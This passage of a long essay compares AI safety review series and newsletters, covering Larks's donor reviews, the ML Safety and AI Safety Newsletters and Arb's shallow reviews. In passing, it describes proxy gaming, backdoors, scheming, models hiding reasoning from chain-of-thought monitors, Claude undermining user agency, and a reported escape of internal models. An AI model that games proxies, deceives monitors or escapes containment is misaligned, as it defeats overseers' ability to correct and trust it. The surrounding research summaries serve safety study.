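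Shah also reviewed this period, but without giving verdicts on the research. He organised *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* by topic and concentrated on articles with some conceptual insight. He said he had barely touched on interpretability and several other areas because he hadn't been following them. In the full version, of about 8,300 words, he tried to represent the different points of view accurately. For instance, he briefly summarised the traditional argument for AI risk as its proponents would, saying that systems which pursue goals will apply a great deal of optimisation and so produce extreme outcomes that normal engineering can't handle. Larks, by contrast, told readers why he didn't believe Critch's argument for catastrophe.

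Larks's way is more useful to someone choosing a charity, provided his criticism is sound, which he didn't always claim. He wrote that he hadn't really followed the maths of one MIRI paper in 2016 and that he didn't understand one step of a proposal by Paul Christiano in 2021. These admissions help readers decide how much weight to give an entry. They come up most often with technical work, which he valued most. He called it "somewhat of a paradox" that, as a non-expert, he could more easily evaluate the less valuable papers.

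### Reserves and urgency

A donor also needs to know whether an organisation needs the money soon. Larks measured this by estimating how many years it could keep going on what it already had:

reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget)

GovAI, an AI governance research group that separated from FHI in 2021, had about $3.5 million in cash and expected this to last two to three years. Larks didn't publish a budget for it, but GovAI presumably expected to spend between about $1.17 million and $1.75 million a year. Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. GovAI expected its cash to last longer than that, but it wasn't actively seeking donations.

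For other organisations he published both figures used in the calculation. The last column below shows how long the same money would have lasted at each organisation's 2021 rate of spending.

| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Planned 2022 spending | Reserves by the formula | Reserves at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11 million | $1.75 million | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| MIRI | $30 million | $6 million | 5.0 years | 4.0 years |
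| GCRI | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| AI Safety Camp | $236,000 | $153,400 | 1.5 years | 8.0 years |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |

(Larks gave 6.2 years for CHAI and 5.2 for MIRI, presumably from unrounded figures.)

AI Safety Camp, which gives newcomers a short research project, had enough money for eight years at its old rate of spending, but only a year and a half under its new plans. An organisation can therefore make its need for money look more urgent by planning to grow. That isn't necessarily misleading, because a donor may want to pay for growth. But a donor who sees only one figure for how long the money will last can't tell whether a donation would prevent a collapse or pay for an expansion.

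The formula also treats all money as equally usable. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had nearly $5.5 million but told Larks it had only about 16 months of reserves, because it couldn't spend restricted funds on general operations. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford said the idea of reserves barely applied to it, since the university required it to fund each employee several years in advance. Larks called his calculations "very naïve" and the results only suggestive. In 2018 he used a slightly different formula that first subtracted committed annual funding from the budget, so that year's figures may not be directly comparable with later ones.

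He preferred charities to hold small reserves because money in the bank could be paying for research now, and because an organisation that doesn't need donors next year has less reason to convince them that its work is valuable. He recognised that if donors always want smaller reserves than charities do, a charity may cut its work to make the money last longer, which gives donors a reason to think it needs even less. This could continue until the charity's budget reached zero, but he was content with that result because the money would go to groups that turned donations into research more quickly.

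### Funders and second preferences

Donors who didn't want to choose between research groups could give to a grant-maker that would choose for them, so Larks reviewed grant-makers too, mostly by checking how often he agreed with them. He calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to individuals and small projects, had granted about $4.96 million in 2021. About 66% of the money went to work relevant to AI, and 85% went to grants he would have made himself. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn, the share going to grants he would have made was 75%. These rates of agreement could help readers who trusted his judgement, but they don't show whether the grants worked.

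In 2021 he tried drawing on other people's judgement by asking each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded. The people working in these groups presumably knew things about one another's staff and plans that an outsider couldn't find out. The Long-Term Future Fund was the clear winner, and general advice to fund something that seemed underfunded came a distant second.

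Larks listed several problems with the poll. Some organisations wouldn't name anyone, and he thought he should have promised to publish only combined results. Those he knew socially were probably more willing to answer, and the answers may have favoured well-known groups. Some organisations might have recommended the fund in the hope of a grant, although he thought each one's share of any extra money would be too small to matter much. He didn't publish the vote counts or the number of replies. Organisations may also have recommended the fund because doing so spared them from choosing among their peers. The poll is decent evidence that people in the field respected the fund, but weaker evidence that it was the best place to donate.

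### The hidden decision

Larks ended the reviews with his own choice, but he encoded it in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone could decode it in seconds with a free tool, but he wanted readers to reach their own conclusion first. In 2018 he also asked them not to skip to the end. That year's review won a prize from the Effective Altruism Forum, whose judges praised him for hiding his conclusions.

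In 2016 he gave to MIRI and FHI, favouring MIRI, and made a smaller donation to GCRI. In 2017 he gave to MIRI and GCRI, and gave much less to AI Impacts, which studies how soon advanced AI might arrive. In 2021 he chose the Long-Term Future Fund and said the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides staff and services to university research groups, would probably have come second.

By the end, in 2021, he passed over every research organisation after reviewing the year's research. He could tell from the papers who was doing good research, but not where a donation would help. He explained that many of the organisations doing the best work were companies or already had enough money, and that others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them.

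He had also criticised the winning fund severely. On 20 December 2021 the grant list on its website was about eight months out of date and lacked about 55 grants worth $3.5 million. The fund had also begun allowing anonymous applications, which made outside scrutiny harder. He donated anyway, partly because the fund had shared enough information with him in private. Most of his readers couldn't see that information, so they had to trust him on the most important part of the case.

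### Track records and personal knowledge

Larks thought many funders looked for brilliant individuals and backed them. He saw merit in this but worried that it rewarded skilled talkers and funders' friends, so he gave more weight to what an organisation had already produced. Ordinary donors also could not easily pay individual researchers directly.

New organisations do badly under this rule because they have no record. Larks accepted that and compared them to start-ups, which raise money first from people who know the founders and later from the public. He thought people close to a new research group should fund it until it has results that strangers can check. This division of labour among donors seems sensible, though it depends on new groups having insiders with money. Larks didn't follow the rule strictly himself. Redwood Research had barely begun publishing in 2021, but he told readers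 that the team members he knew were "pretty talented".

One year's record can also be unrepresentative. Larks hoped that output didn't vary much from year to year, but MIRI's did. In 2016 it published *Logical Induction*, on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, and Larks was very impressed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, largely because the paper had impressed one of its reviewers. Larks refused to credit the same paper twice, and he thought 2017, judged by published papers alone, looked like "something of a 'down year'". If good theoretical work arrives in occasional large pieces, a donor would do better to average several reviews than to follow the latest one.

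Larks also started with a mild preference for projects outside Berkeley and San Francisco, because he thought the field was too concentrated there and considered the area expensive and dysfunctional. One reader suggested comparing similar groups in California and England instead of relying on general arguments. Larks doubted that the data could support this, and thought it would hardly matter, because once he had read an organisation's papers, he could learn little more about the quality of its research from its location.

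### Papers and outreach

Larks concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure than outreach, and because he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers, which good technical work would do best. He opposed campaigning for regulation because it might lead researchers to see safety as something hostile outsiders were imposing on them, and he expected no useful policy without their agreement. He said policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good.

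Judging groups by their papers didn't work for those that mainly did something other than research, as he found in 2016 with the Future of Life Institute. The institute was distributing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, and he read more than 26 of the papers it had funded before deciding that this was the wrong way to judge it. Its main contribution was building consensus, for instance by getting leading AI researchers to sign an open letter, and he couldn't tell how much of the field's growing respectability was due to the institute.

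### Research that nobody outside could read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks thought this could be justified, since some safety research might help people build dangerous systems. Donors who insisted on seeing everything would be paying researchers to reveal things that ought to stay secret. But people could exploit donors who funded anyone claiming to have important secrets. An organisation might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

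He considered some ways donors could judge secret research. They could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted, but he didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. A few large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but he didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI. In the end he gave the secret research little credit.

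Two years later MIRI announced that the research directions it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of its engineers left. By Larks's figures, MIRI had spent $3.75 million in 2018, $6 million in 2019 and about $7.5 million in 2020. Donors who heeded his caution would have avoided funding a programme that its own leaders judged unsuccessful. One case can't establish the general rule, though, because a secret programme that succeeded might have looked the same from outside.

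### Silence about weak work

By 2018 AI safety had become better funded and more respectable, and Larks thought newcomers to the field were producing a lot of poor work. He said many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was very bad at stopping them. Most researchers responded by ignoring these papers, which took little effort and avoided annoying anyone.

Larks argued against doing so because a mass of weak papers could damage the field's reputation and use up scarce funding, and everyone who came across a bad paper would have to work out for themselves that it was bad. He also doubted that bad work was as easy to recognize as people assumed, because he had seen people he respected take seriously work that he found pointless. At other times someone had persuaded him that work he admired was very bad, but he had learned of their opinion only by chance, and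 people without the right friends might never hear it.

After making this case, he said he would mostly go along with the silence anyway. He disliked acting alone and admitted to being "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse". The papers by Critch and by Kenton and colleagues that he criticized were ones he had thought worth including. In 2017 he had also declined to name papers that he thought would speed up dangerous AI while solving only minor safety problems.

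A paper's absence from a review is hard to interpret, because Larks may not have seen the paper, may not have had time to read it, or may have thought it worthless. He repeatedly asked people not to take omission as an insult, but donors trying to avoid bad work couldn't tell which omitted papers he thought were bad. Shah's readers had a similar difficulty with his mild opinions, although Larks did at least say what he disliked about the papers he included.

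### Conflicts of interest and mistakes

Larks started out strict about conflicts of interest. In 2016 he complained that the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI were "painful to read", because analysts would normally avoid sharing a house with the people they assess, or dating their co-workers. He disclosed that he had once interned at MIRI, had applied for a job at FHI and had friends at many of the organisations. In 2017 he added that he had no financial ties to them except as a donor.

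By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest, and said a separate ethical constraint prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He told readers to assume he could have a conflict with any organisation in the review, and repeated in the coded conclusion that they shouldn't take his donation as a recommendation.

This was honest, but readers could do little with it. When Shah disclosed that he had co-written a paper covered in his own newsletter, readers could discount that one entry. Larks's readers would have had to discount all 31 entries by the same unknown amount. This is less of a problem for the entries on papers, because anyone can check a criticism of an experiment against the paper. Readers have no similar way to check his views on a fund manager's judgement or on what an organisation had shown him privately.

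Larks agreed with another writer that almost everyone qualified to evaluate Open Philanthropy had received money from it or might want some.

To catch errors, Larks showed drafts of the relevant sections to the organisations he covered, six of them in 2016 and at least 22 in 2021. Some mistakes remained, and a commenter on the 2021 review pointed out that he had given the wrong affiliation for one author of a paper on truthfulness in language models. The commenter also clarified that the paper's results rested on human judgements, because Larks's summary could have suggested that GPT-3 had done the evaluating. Showing organisations their entries may also have led him to soften a few, though the criticism that remained suggests that he was willing to disagree with them. He warned that he had not generally checked the proofs in the papers and that he trusted researchers to have reported their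 simulations honestly.

### The reply to the 2020 review

Alex Flint helped check Larks's drafts in 2016 and 2017. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, he called the work heroic but disputed one of the ideas behind it.

Larks had a simple model of how the field would succeed. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts people to the field, and then solve some of them, which brings prestige and attracts more people, who repeat the process. Flint thought this was "completely wrong". He argued that the field most needed depth, meaning technical work that really improves people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and he expected growth to reduce depth by default. He thought large companies and large codebases can still support important work, but that most people who try to do it get distracted by the mess accumulating around them. He accepted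 that the field would have to grow, but wanted growth to be a by-product of the search for depth.

A commenter named Linda disagreed with Flint about the noise. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, so it didn't matter to him how much of it was bad. She thought academics did little deep work mainly because they were under constant pressure to publish. Flint replied with a narrower claim. He was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety, but he objected to attracting people with prestige, because it could draw in those who didn't much care about the problem and distract those who did.

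Linda's point about publishing also applies to the reviews. Flint praised Larks for not simply counting papers, but an organisation still had to publish something within the year that an outsider could read if it wanted to impress him. In 2017 Larks waited to review MIRI's online research notes until someone had written them up as papers, and in 2016 he urged the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had published no research on its website, to put some out. This was reasonable from a donor's point of view, but it would also have pushed researchers a little towards work that they could finish and explain by November.

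Flint doubted that anyone could assess depth quickly. He asked which research from 2012, or from 2018, had moved the field forward, and thought the question extremely hard to answer even with years of hindsight. Larks had to answer it for each year's papers within weeks of the year's end. He sometimes looked back, as with the Open Philanthropy fellows, but he didn't systematically check which of his old verdicts on papers had held up.

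## What did the ML Safety Newsletter add?

Dan Hendrycks, who had summarised robustness papers for the Alignment Newsletter, started the ML Safety Newsletter in autumn 2021 to reach machine-learning researchers who didn't follow alignment. In the first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he called the newsletter part of a larger community-building effort. He planned to publish monthly and cover empirical research in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

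Hendrycks was already trying to reach the same people with a research paper. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) sets out safety problems that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues thought the field was ready to work on. The paper was a highlight of issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast released in audio as *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* on 20 October 2021. Hendrycks wrote the newsletter's summary of the paper himself, and said the paper was meant to make the case for safety to the wider machine-learning community. But Shah had not tried to attract outsiders to the Alignment Newsletter, so Hendrycks probably needed a second newsletter to reach the people his paper was for.

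### A different way of dividing the field

Hendrycks and his co-authors sorted safety research by how it addresses hazards. Robustness research helps a system withstand hazards, such as an attacker's inputs or events unlike anything in its training. Monitoring research helps people identify hazards, for example by detecting anomalies. Alignment research steers the system itself, and a fourth category deals with hazards in how people deploy it. In issue 1, Hendrycks called this fourth category "External Safety" and included a study of security flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The name later became "Systemic Safety" on the ML Safety website and in the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues at NeurIPS in 2022.

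The ML Safety Newsletter has alignment as one of its four categories, whereas the Alignment Forum uses the word for the whole subject. The newsletter puts interpretability under monitoring, with the label "transparency", and has no category for agent foundations, a heading in the Alignment Newsletter. This arrangement suited the readers Hendrycks wanted. Someone who trained image classifiers to cope with unusual pictures would find their specialty at the top of issue 1 and could see why it was there without accepting any argument about superintelligence.

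Hendrycks explained his preference for such topics in a January 2024 forum comment, posted as Dan H. He argued that subjects from AI security, such as adversarial robustness and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), had proved more relevant to existential risk than the subjects favoured by people worried about that risk, including decision theory, inverse reinforcement learning and infra-Bayesianism. Larger models pick up a common-sense understanding of what people like, he said, but they don't automatically become extremely reliable, so reliability needs separate work. He also complained that the community paid far more attention to a topic once someone attached a story about dangerous general AI to it. He had been recommending work on backdoors since about 2019.

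His point about reliability is substantive, but his claim about track records is harder to assess because he gave no tally of which topics had produced useful results. Readers looking for theoretical work won't find much of it in a newsletter that follows these preferences.

The categories were also an unreliable guide to the work he did include. In issue 1 he listed a report on building truthful and honest models under "monitoring", but in issue 2 he put a paper on a helpful, honest and harmless text assistant under "alignment". By 2025 the newsletter had dropped the categories. Issue 16, *Prophet Arena*, has three items, on forecasting, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and attacks on AI agents, with no headings to group them.

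### An early issue and a recent one

Issue 1 covered 15 papers, including ICLR submissions still under review. Three papers got summaries of roughly 75 to 95 words, and the other 12 got a line each.

One of the three longer entries is about proxy gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. The paper documents it in several simulated settings, including traffic control and blood glucose control, and tests anomaly detection as a way to catch it. The summary leaves out how much damage the gaming did and how well the detector worked. In another entry, Hendrycks reported that a change to an image classifier raised its accuracy on cartoons, paintings and similar images from 33.0% to 44.8%, and added that nobody was sure why it worked so well. Remarks like that are the closest issue 1 comes to opinion, and Hendrycks, unlike Shah, didn't separate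 them from the summary.

Issue 2, *Adversarial Training* (2021), which Hendrycks posted as Dan H, has similar short entries, including two on disappointing results. Researchers at Meta AI had people repeatedly look for a model's errors and add corrected examples to its training data, and found sharply diminishing returns. Another group tested feature visualisations, synthetic images meant to show what a part of a network responds to. These helped people predict the network's behaviour only slightly, and ordinary photographs worked about as well. Both results are useful to anyone planning similar research, and the two entries together take less than a minute to read.

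The longest summary in issue 2, at about 120 words, is of a paper Hendrycks co-wrote, and he used "we" in it. His group had marked morally significant events in text adventure games and found that about 17% of the actions the games rewarded were immoral. They then used a separate model to filter out an agent's unethical choices. Hendrycks suggested that a reliable enough filter could stop advanced agents from doing many clearly harmful things, whereas Shah had given no opinion on a paper of his own.

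The ML Safety Newsletter had become much more selective by issue 19, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (March 2026). The issue covers four papers in entries of roughly 220 to 300 words, about three times the length of the main summaries in issue 1. It names the laboratories and universities behind each paper but no conferences. Each entry opens with a one-sentence summary and ends with a passage called "Why This Matters".

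The extra length lets a reader follow a method. The first entry describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the company's safety policy. In a quarter of the training, the model did a task and then reported on its own compliance. A second model judged whether the report was accurate, and GPT-5 earned reward for accuracy whether or not it had broken the rules. The researchers used separate examples for ordinary task training, so that the model would have no incentive to hide violations for a better task score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained model confessed much more often than the ordinary one. The entry doesn't give the size of the increase, but it has enough detail for a reader to start trying the method.

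The "Why This Matters" passages serve some of the same purpose as Shah's opinions, though they mostly explain why a result is important and seldom question it. The confession entry does warn that the method won't catch all deception. The entry on disempowerment is weaker. It covers a study in which researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations where Claude undermined users' agency or distorted their view of reality. The entry acknowledges that chat data alone make it difficult to measure how often users really lose control of their decisions, but a few lines later it concludes that a "substantial fraction of users" are surrendering agency to Claude, an inconsistency that a sceptical second reader would probably have caught.

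The ML Safety Newsletter could be more opinionated when a paper criticised the field. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied too much on anecdotes and often lacked control conditions. Issue 15 defended some everyday mental language, such as "thinking", because purely mechanical descriptions can be long and unclear, but accepted that careless claims could make the research look alarmist.

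### When the issues came out

| Issue | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn 2021 | ICLR submissions |
| 2 | 9 December 2021 | Adversarial training |
| 3 | Between December 2021 and autumn 2022 | NeurIPS papers |
| 4 | Between December 2021 and autumn 2022 | Interpretability |
| 5 | Autumn 2022 | Prizes and competitions |
| 6–8 | Between autumn 2022 and spring 2023 | Lie detection (7), mechanistic interpretability (8) |
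| 9 | Spring 2023 | Verifying large training runs |
| 10 | 13 September 2023 | Attacks on language and vision models |
| 11–13 | Between September 2023 and mid-2025 | |
| 14 | Around mid-2025 | Defences against prompt injection |
| 15 | Around August 2025 | Harm by AI agents |
| 16 | Around September 2025 | Forecasting |
| 17 | 19 November 2025 | Measuring general abilities |
| 18 | 20 January 2026 | Generating attacks automatically |
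| 19 | 12 March 2026 | Confessions, disempowerment |
| 20 | Between March and June 2026 | |
| 21 | By June 2026 | Political manipulation |

The approximate dates for issues 14 to 16 come from the ages listed by Reletter. That directory still listed issue 18 as the latest about four months after that issue appeared, although issue 19 was already out.

Hendrycks had dropped the word "monthly" by issue 2. The first ten issues came out about two and a half months apart on average. Issue 10 appeared in September 2023, according to Dan H's posting history. The pace then fell by about half, and the next four issues took until around mid-2025. It later recovered, with issue 18 coming 62 days after issue 17 and issue 19 coming 51 days after that.

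It isn't clear whether the newsletter was still appearing in late 2026. Issue 21, the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, is the latest on record. At one issue every two months, the newsletter would have reached about issue 24 by December.

The ML Safety Newsletter changed writers at least twice. Hendrycks was still writing as "I" in issue 4, but by issue 7 the introduction read "CAIS is writing a safety newsletter". More recently, Alice Blair has written it and posted issues 17 to 19 on LessWrong.

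As the issues covered fewer papers, readers could find more on a Reddit forum that Hendrycks announced in issue 4. His team added safety papers to it every night. Such a feed can include far more papers than a newsletter, but readers have to work out each paper's findings themselves.

### The AI Safety Newsletter

CAIS launched a second newsletter, the AI Safety Newsletter, in spring 2023. In issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter, CAIS told researchers that the new one would be more frequent, go beyond technical papers and suit a broader audience. The AI Safety Newsletter was weekly that summer, fortnightly by the autumn and roughly monthly by spring 2024. It was again about monthly between October 2025 and February 2026, and appeared every second Tuesday from 21 July to 24 November 2026.

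| | ML Safety Newsletter | AI Safety Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 |
| Latest known issue | 21, by June 2026 | 86, on 24 November 2026 |
| Average interval | Nearly three months | About two weeks |
| Reader | Machine-learning researchers | Anyone, with no technical background |
| Main content | Papers | Policy, companies, incidents, some research |

Issue 86 of the AI Safety Newsletter leads with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as it went public, and also covers lawsuits over loss of control and Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia. Issue 74, *The Pope's Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, opens with a papal document on AI and includes the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Of the 19 main titles from issue 68 to issue 86, only one, on AI wellbeing, plainly announces research. But the issues contain more technical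 content than their titles suggest. Issue 82 also covers a benchmark of models' tendency to cheat, and issue 80 covers two technical reports on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The AI Safety Newsletter may have taken effort away from the ML Safety Newsletter. Hendrycks and CAIS published nine issues of the older newsletter in the year and a half before the new one launched, but only four in the next two years. The AI Safety Newsletter passed issue 50 in 2025. CAIS's other projects, including a textbook, could also have caused the slowdown.

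The ML Safety Newsletter had also covered other news in place of papers before its sister newsletter existed. Issue 5 was about prizes, including a competition with $250,000 in total and another with individual prizes of up to $1.5 million. The next issue was meant to return to empirical research. Issue 5 was useful to researchers who might enter a competition that autumn, but it is of little use to anyone looking up a method now.

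When news replaces paper summaries, the record loses the details that let a researcher judge or reuse a result. A reporter could accurately write that OpenAI had taught GPT-5 to confess without mentioning that the two kinds of training were kept separate. The subjects change too. An editor writing for the public has little reason to report that feature visualisations work about as well as photographs, and few other publications will report it either. Newspapers do cover elections, lawsuits and changes of chief executive, so a future reader could reconstruct those stories without CAIS.

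News coverage records some events that research summaries miss. In August 2026 the AI Safety Newsletter reported that internal models had escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a researcher studying how to contain AI systems would want a record of that even if no one wrote a paper about it. But someone who read the newsletter instead of a research digest would learn much more about what had gone wrong than about which remedies researchers had tried.

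### What an organisation can and can't guarantee

Shah's newsletter depended on him, whereas CAIS has kept the AI Safety Newsletter going through many changes of staff. At least ten people besides Hendrycks have worked on it. Reletter lists Aidan O'Gara and Corin Katzke among the earlier writers. Stockton and Hendrycks (2026) wrote *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* in February, and Laura Hiscott has been the first-named author since at least June. Blair has worked on both CAIS newsletters, so CAIS could also move a writer between them.

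The ML Safety Newsletter slowed down for nearly two years even though the same organisation was behind it. An organisation can replace a writer who leaves, but it also decides which publication gets the writer's time. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Center for AI Safety 2023 Year in Review* (2023), CAIS believes that reducing risks from AI requires prompt research and regulation, and divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. A general newsletter serves advocacy directly, while a digest for specialists helps build the field more slowly, and CAIS can postpone an issue of the digest with little immediate harm.

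CAIS also does its own research, and its newsletter covers some of it. Issue 19 includes a CAIS paper on stealing a model by compressing it heavily, then repairing the damage with a little further training. One of the two papers in issue 21 is also by CAIS. CAIS is named in the entries, so readers can allow for the conflict of interest. But each issue covers so few papers that including one by CAIS leaves less room for work by outside groups.

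## How are the shallow reviews made, and how reliable are they?

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has about 800 links, most of them with only a title and an author's name. By comparison, issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, which came out three months later in March 2026, covered four papers. Gavin Leech and his colleagues made the review to help readers look up a half-remembered project, see what else people were working on, and find someone to ask about it. They call it shallow because they specialize in almost none of its subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

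They also don't rate the work. One commenter had urged them not to produce the review, because its length would make people think the field was making a lot of progress. They disagreed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), but warned readers that activity isn't progress and linked to another researcher's opinion on the year's best work. Leech does comment on the field as a whole, and by 2025 his commentary had grown to about 6,000 words, which he published separately.

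### Three editions

Leech posted the first shallow review in November 2023, after a year in which Larks had published no review. He thought people couldn't allocate resources well without knowing where resources were already going, and that most existing overviews of the field were too old to help. He and his co-author, Stag, included any project they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Leech had applied for a grant for the work but finished it without funding. He disclosed that he had worked with some of the groups in the review.

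Leech, who posts on LessWrong as technicalities, wrote the 2024 edition with Stag, Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and jordine. Donors on the funding site Manifund paid for it, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy. This time the authors searched arXiv and conference programmes for work that never appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100, judged by readers' votes and novelty. They chose what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them.

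Arb Research produced the 2025 edition with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The review covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Late November | 29 December | 17 December |
| Funding | None | Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About an hour | About two hours |
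| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Main headings | Understanding models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, theory | The same, plus safety by design | Black-box safety, white-box safety, safety by construction, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, multi-agent work, evaluations |

According to the shallow review, the number of links jumped from 300 to 800 because the search was more thorough and the field had grown. It estimates that the field grew by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360. Most of the increase therefore came from the search and the way the review listed papers, so the link counts are a poor measure of how fast the field is growing.

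After the 2025 edition, one of the authors told a reader that they were thinking of updating the review in real time instead of annually, and would discuss it "once we've recovered". As of 5 December 2026, neither a 2026 edition nor a continuously updated one seems to have appeared. Two of the three earlier editions came out later in December, so a 2026 edition wouldn't be late yet.

### Agendas as entries

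The research agendas listed in the reviews vary in how organised they are. Some are deliberate programmes, such as Anthropic's attempt to find the circuits inside a model, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a particular computation. Others are labels that the authors needed for filing. One of these is "iterative alignment", which covers nudging a model towards better behaviour by adjusting its output. It has no leader, though the authors estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it.

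This unit suits established work best. The 2024 review acknowledges that it leaves out exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". The 2025 review tried to include early ideas that were hard to explain, but says it mostly failed and ended up with problems people could already write papers about.

In 2023 Leech assigned each piece of work to a single category, but the 2025 review lists a paper wherever it seemed relevant. One paper by Miles Wang and colleagues is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. It appears under OpenAI, emergent misalignment, character training, and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training). Readers can find it under any of those entries, but anyone who adds up the papers in each entry will count it four times.

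The headings have also changed with each edition. In 2024 the reviewers noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that their categories were wrong or that a tree was the wrong structure. The 2025 edition replaced the main division, between understanding models and controlling them, with one between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. It also defined agendas more by the kind of solution and less by the charisma of the people behind them. The reviewers tried using software to build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

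### One entry in full

The entry on chain-of-thought monitoring in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has every field. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The entry first defines the agenda in one sentence as supervising this reasoning to detect misalignment, scheming or deception, instead of studying what happens inside the model.

The "theory of change" field explains how the work is supposed to help. If the written reasoning shows what a model intends, a person or another AI can read it and catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. According to the review, this depends on whether the reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether training pushes the model to obscure it.

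Arb Research then labels the general approach "engineering" and the target case "average", using a scheme by Richard Ngo, the early contributor to the Alignment Newsletter. The target case is how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter most. In the easiest case, models reason honestly in writing and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than aligned behaviour. In the hardest, models widely seek power, hide messages in their output and coordinate in strange ways. "Average" appears to mean the easiest case, not the one in between. The methods section calls this case "optimistic", but according to a footnote in the 2024 edition, Ngo's own term was "average-case".

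*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* also gives a guess at which fundamental problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. For chain-of-thought monitoring, the review lists three, including the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. On the website version, readers can look up agendas by problem. There are 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or correction. These counts don't show how much work goes into each problem, because an agenda with one researcher counts the same as an agenda with a hundred.

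Another field, "some names", lists a group called Aether and 13 researchers, including Rohin Shah. The funders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the estimated staff is between 10 and 100 full-time equivalents. The "see also" line lists interpretability and tests of whether models can hide messages in their text.

The entry lists 17 outputs and four critiques. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* appears in both lists, which is reasonable because the people who work on monitoring also test its limits. But the entry gives only its title, so a reader has to open the paper to find out how often the models left something out. Shah or Larks would probably have explained the experiment in a paragraph. The entry is good for finding papers and people, but much less useful for learning whether monitoring works.

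### How Arb Research made the 2025 edition

Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. Some academics say "steerability" instead of "alignment". It had to remove papers on indexing sequences, which the search had picked up because "alignment" has an unrelated meaning there. It added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged as AI, and links from four other people's collections. It also used conference and workshop pages, and a year of Twitter, a source it described as "ad hoc".

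After gathering about 300 links by hand, the reviewers decided to automate part of the work. They wrote software to download pages, and used language models to extract details such as metadata, remove irrelevant links, suggest an agenda for each remaining link and help with the final formatting. They gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

The models still systematically left things out, so people went back through the links that had passed the filter and reclassified them. This would catch a paper that a model had misclassified, but not one it had wrongly discarded. The authors reduced that risk by setting the filter to keep anything doubtful, and they added many more links by hand.

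The reviewers' totals don't quite agree. They report more than 2,000 links in one place, more than 3,000 in another and 3,300 in the published data. Either about 700 or about 800 of these made it into the review, which is between a fifth and two fifths, depending on the figures used. The totals probably come from different stages of the work.

The team divided about 70 agendas among its members. At two hours per agenda, that comes to about 140 hours, about as long as Shah spent on eight issues of his newsletter. This works out to roughly ten minutes for each link in the finished review, which is enough to read an abstract and decide where a paper belongs, but rarely enough to check its results.

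To find critiques, the authors searched LessWrong for posts linking to the work, looked up citations on Google Scholar, and used a commercial tool that tracks links between websites. They thought technical critiques were fairly rare and that they had probably missed many of them. An entry without critiques could therefore mean that nobody had criticised the agenda or that the authors hadn't found the criticism.

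Ten friends who worked in AI safety read the roughly 80-page draft. Arb then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The review thanks 34 people by name for feedback or other help.

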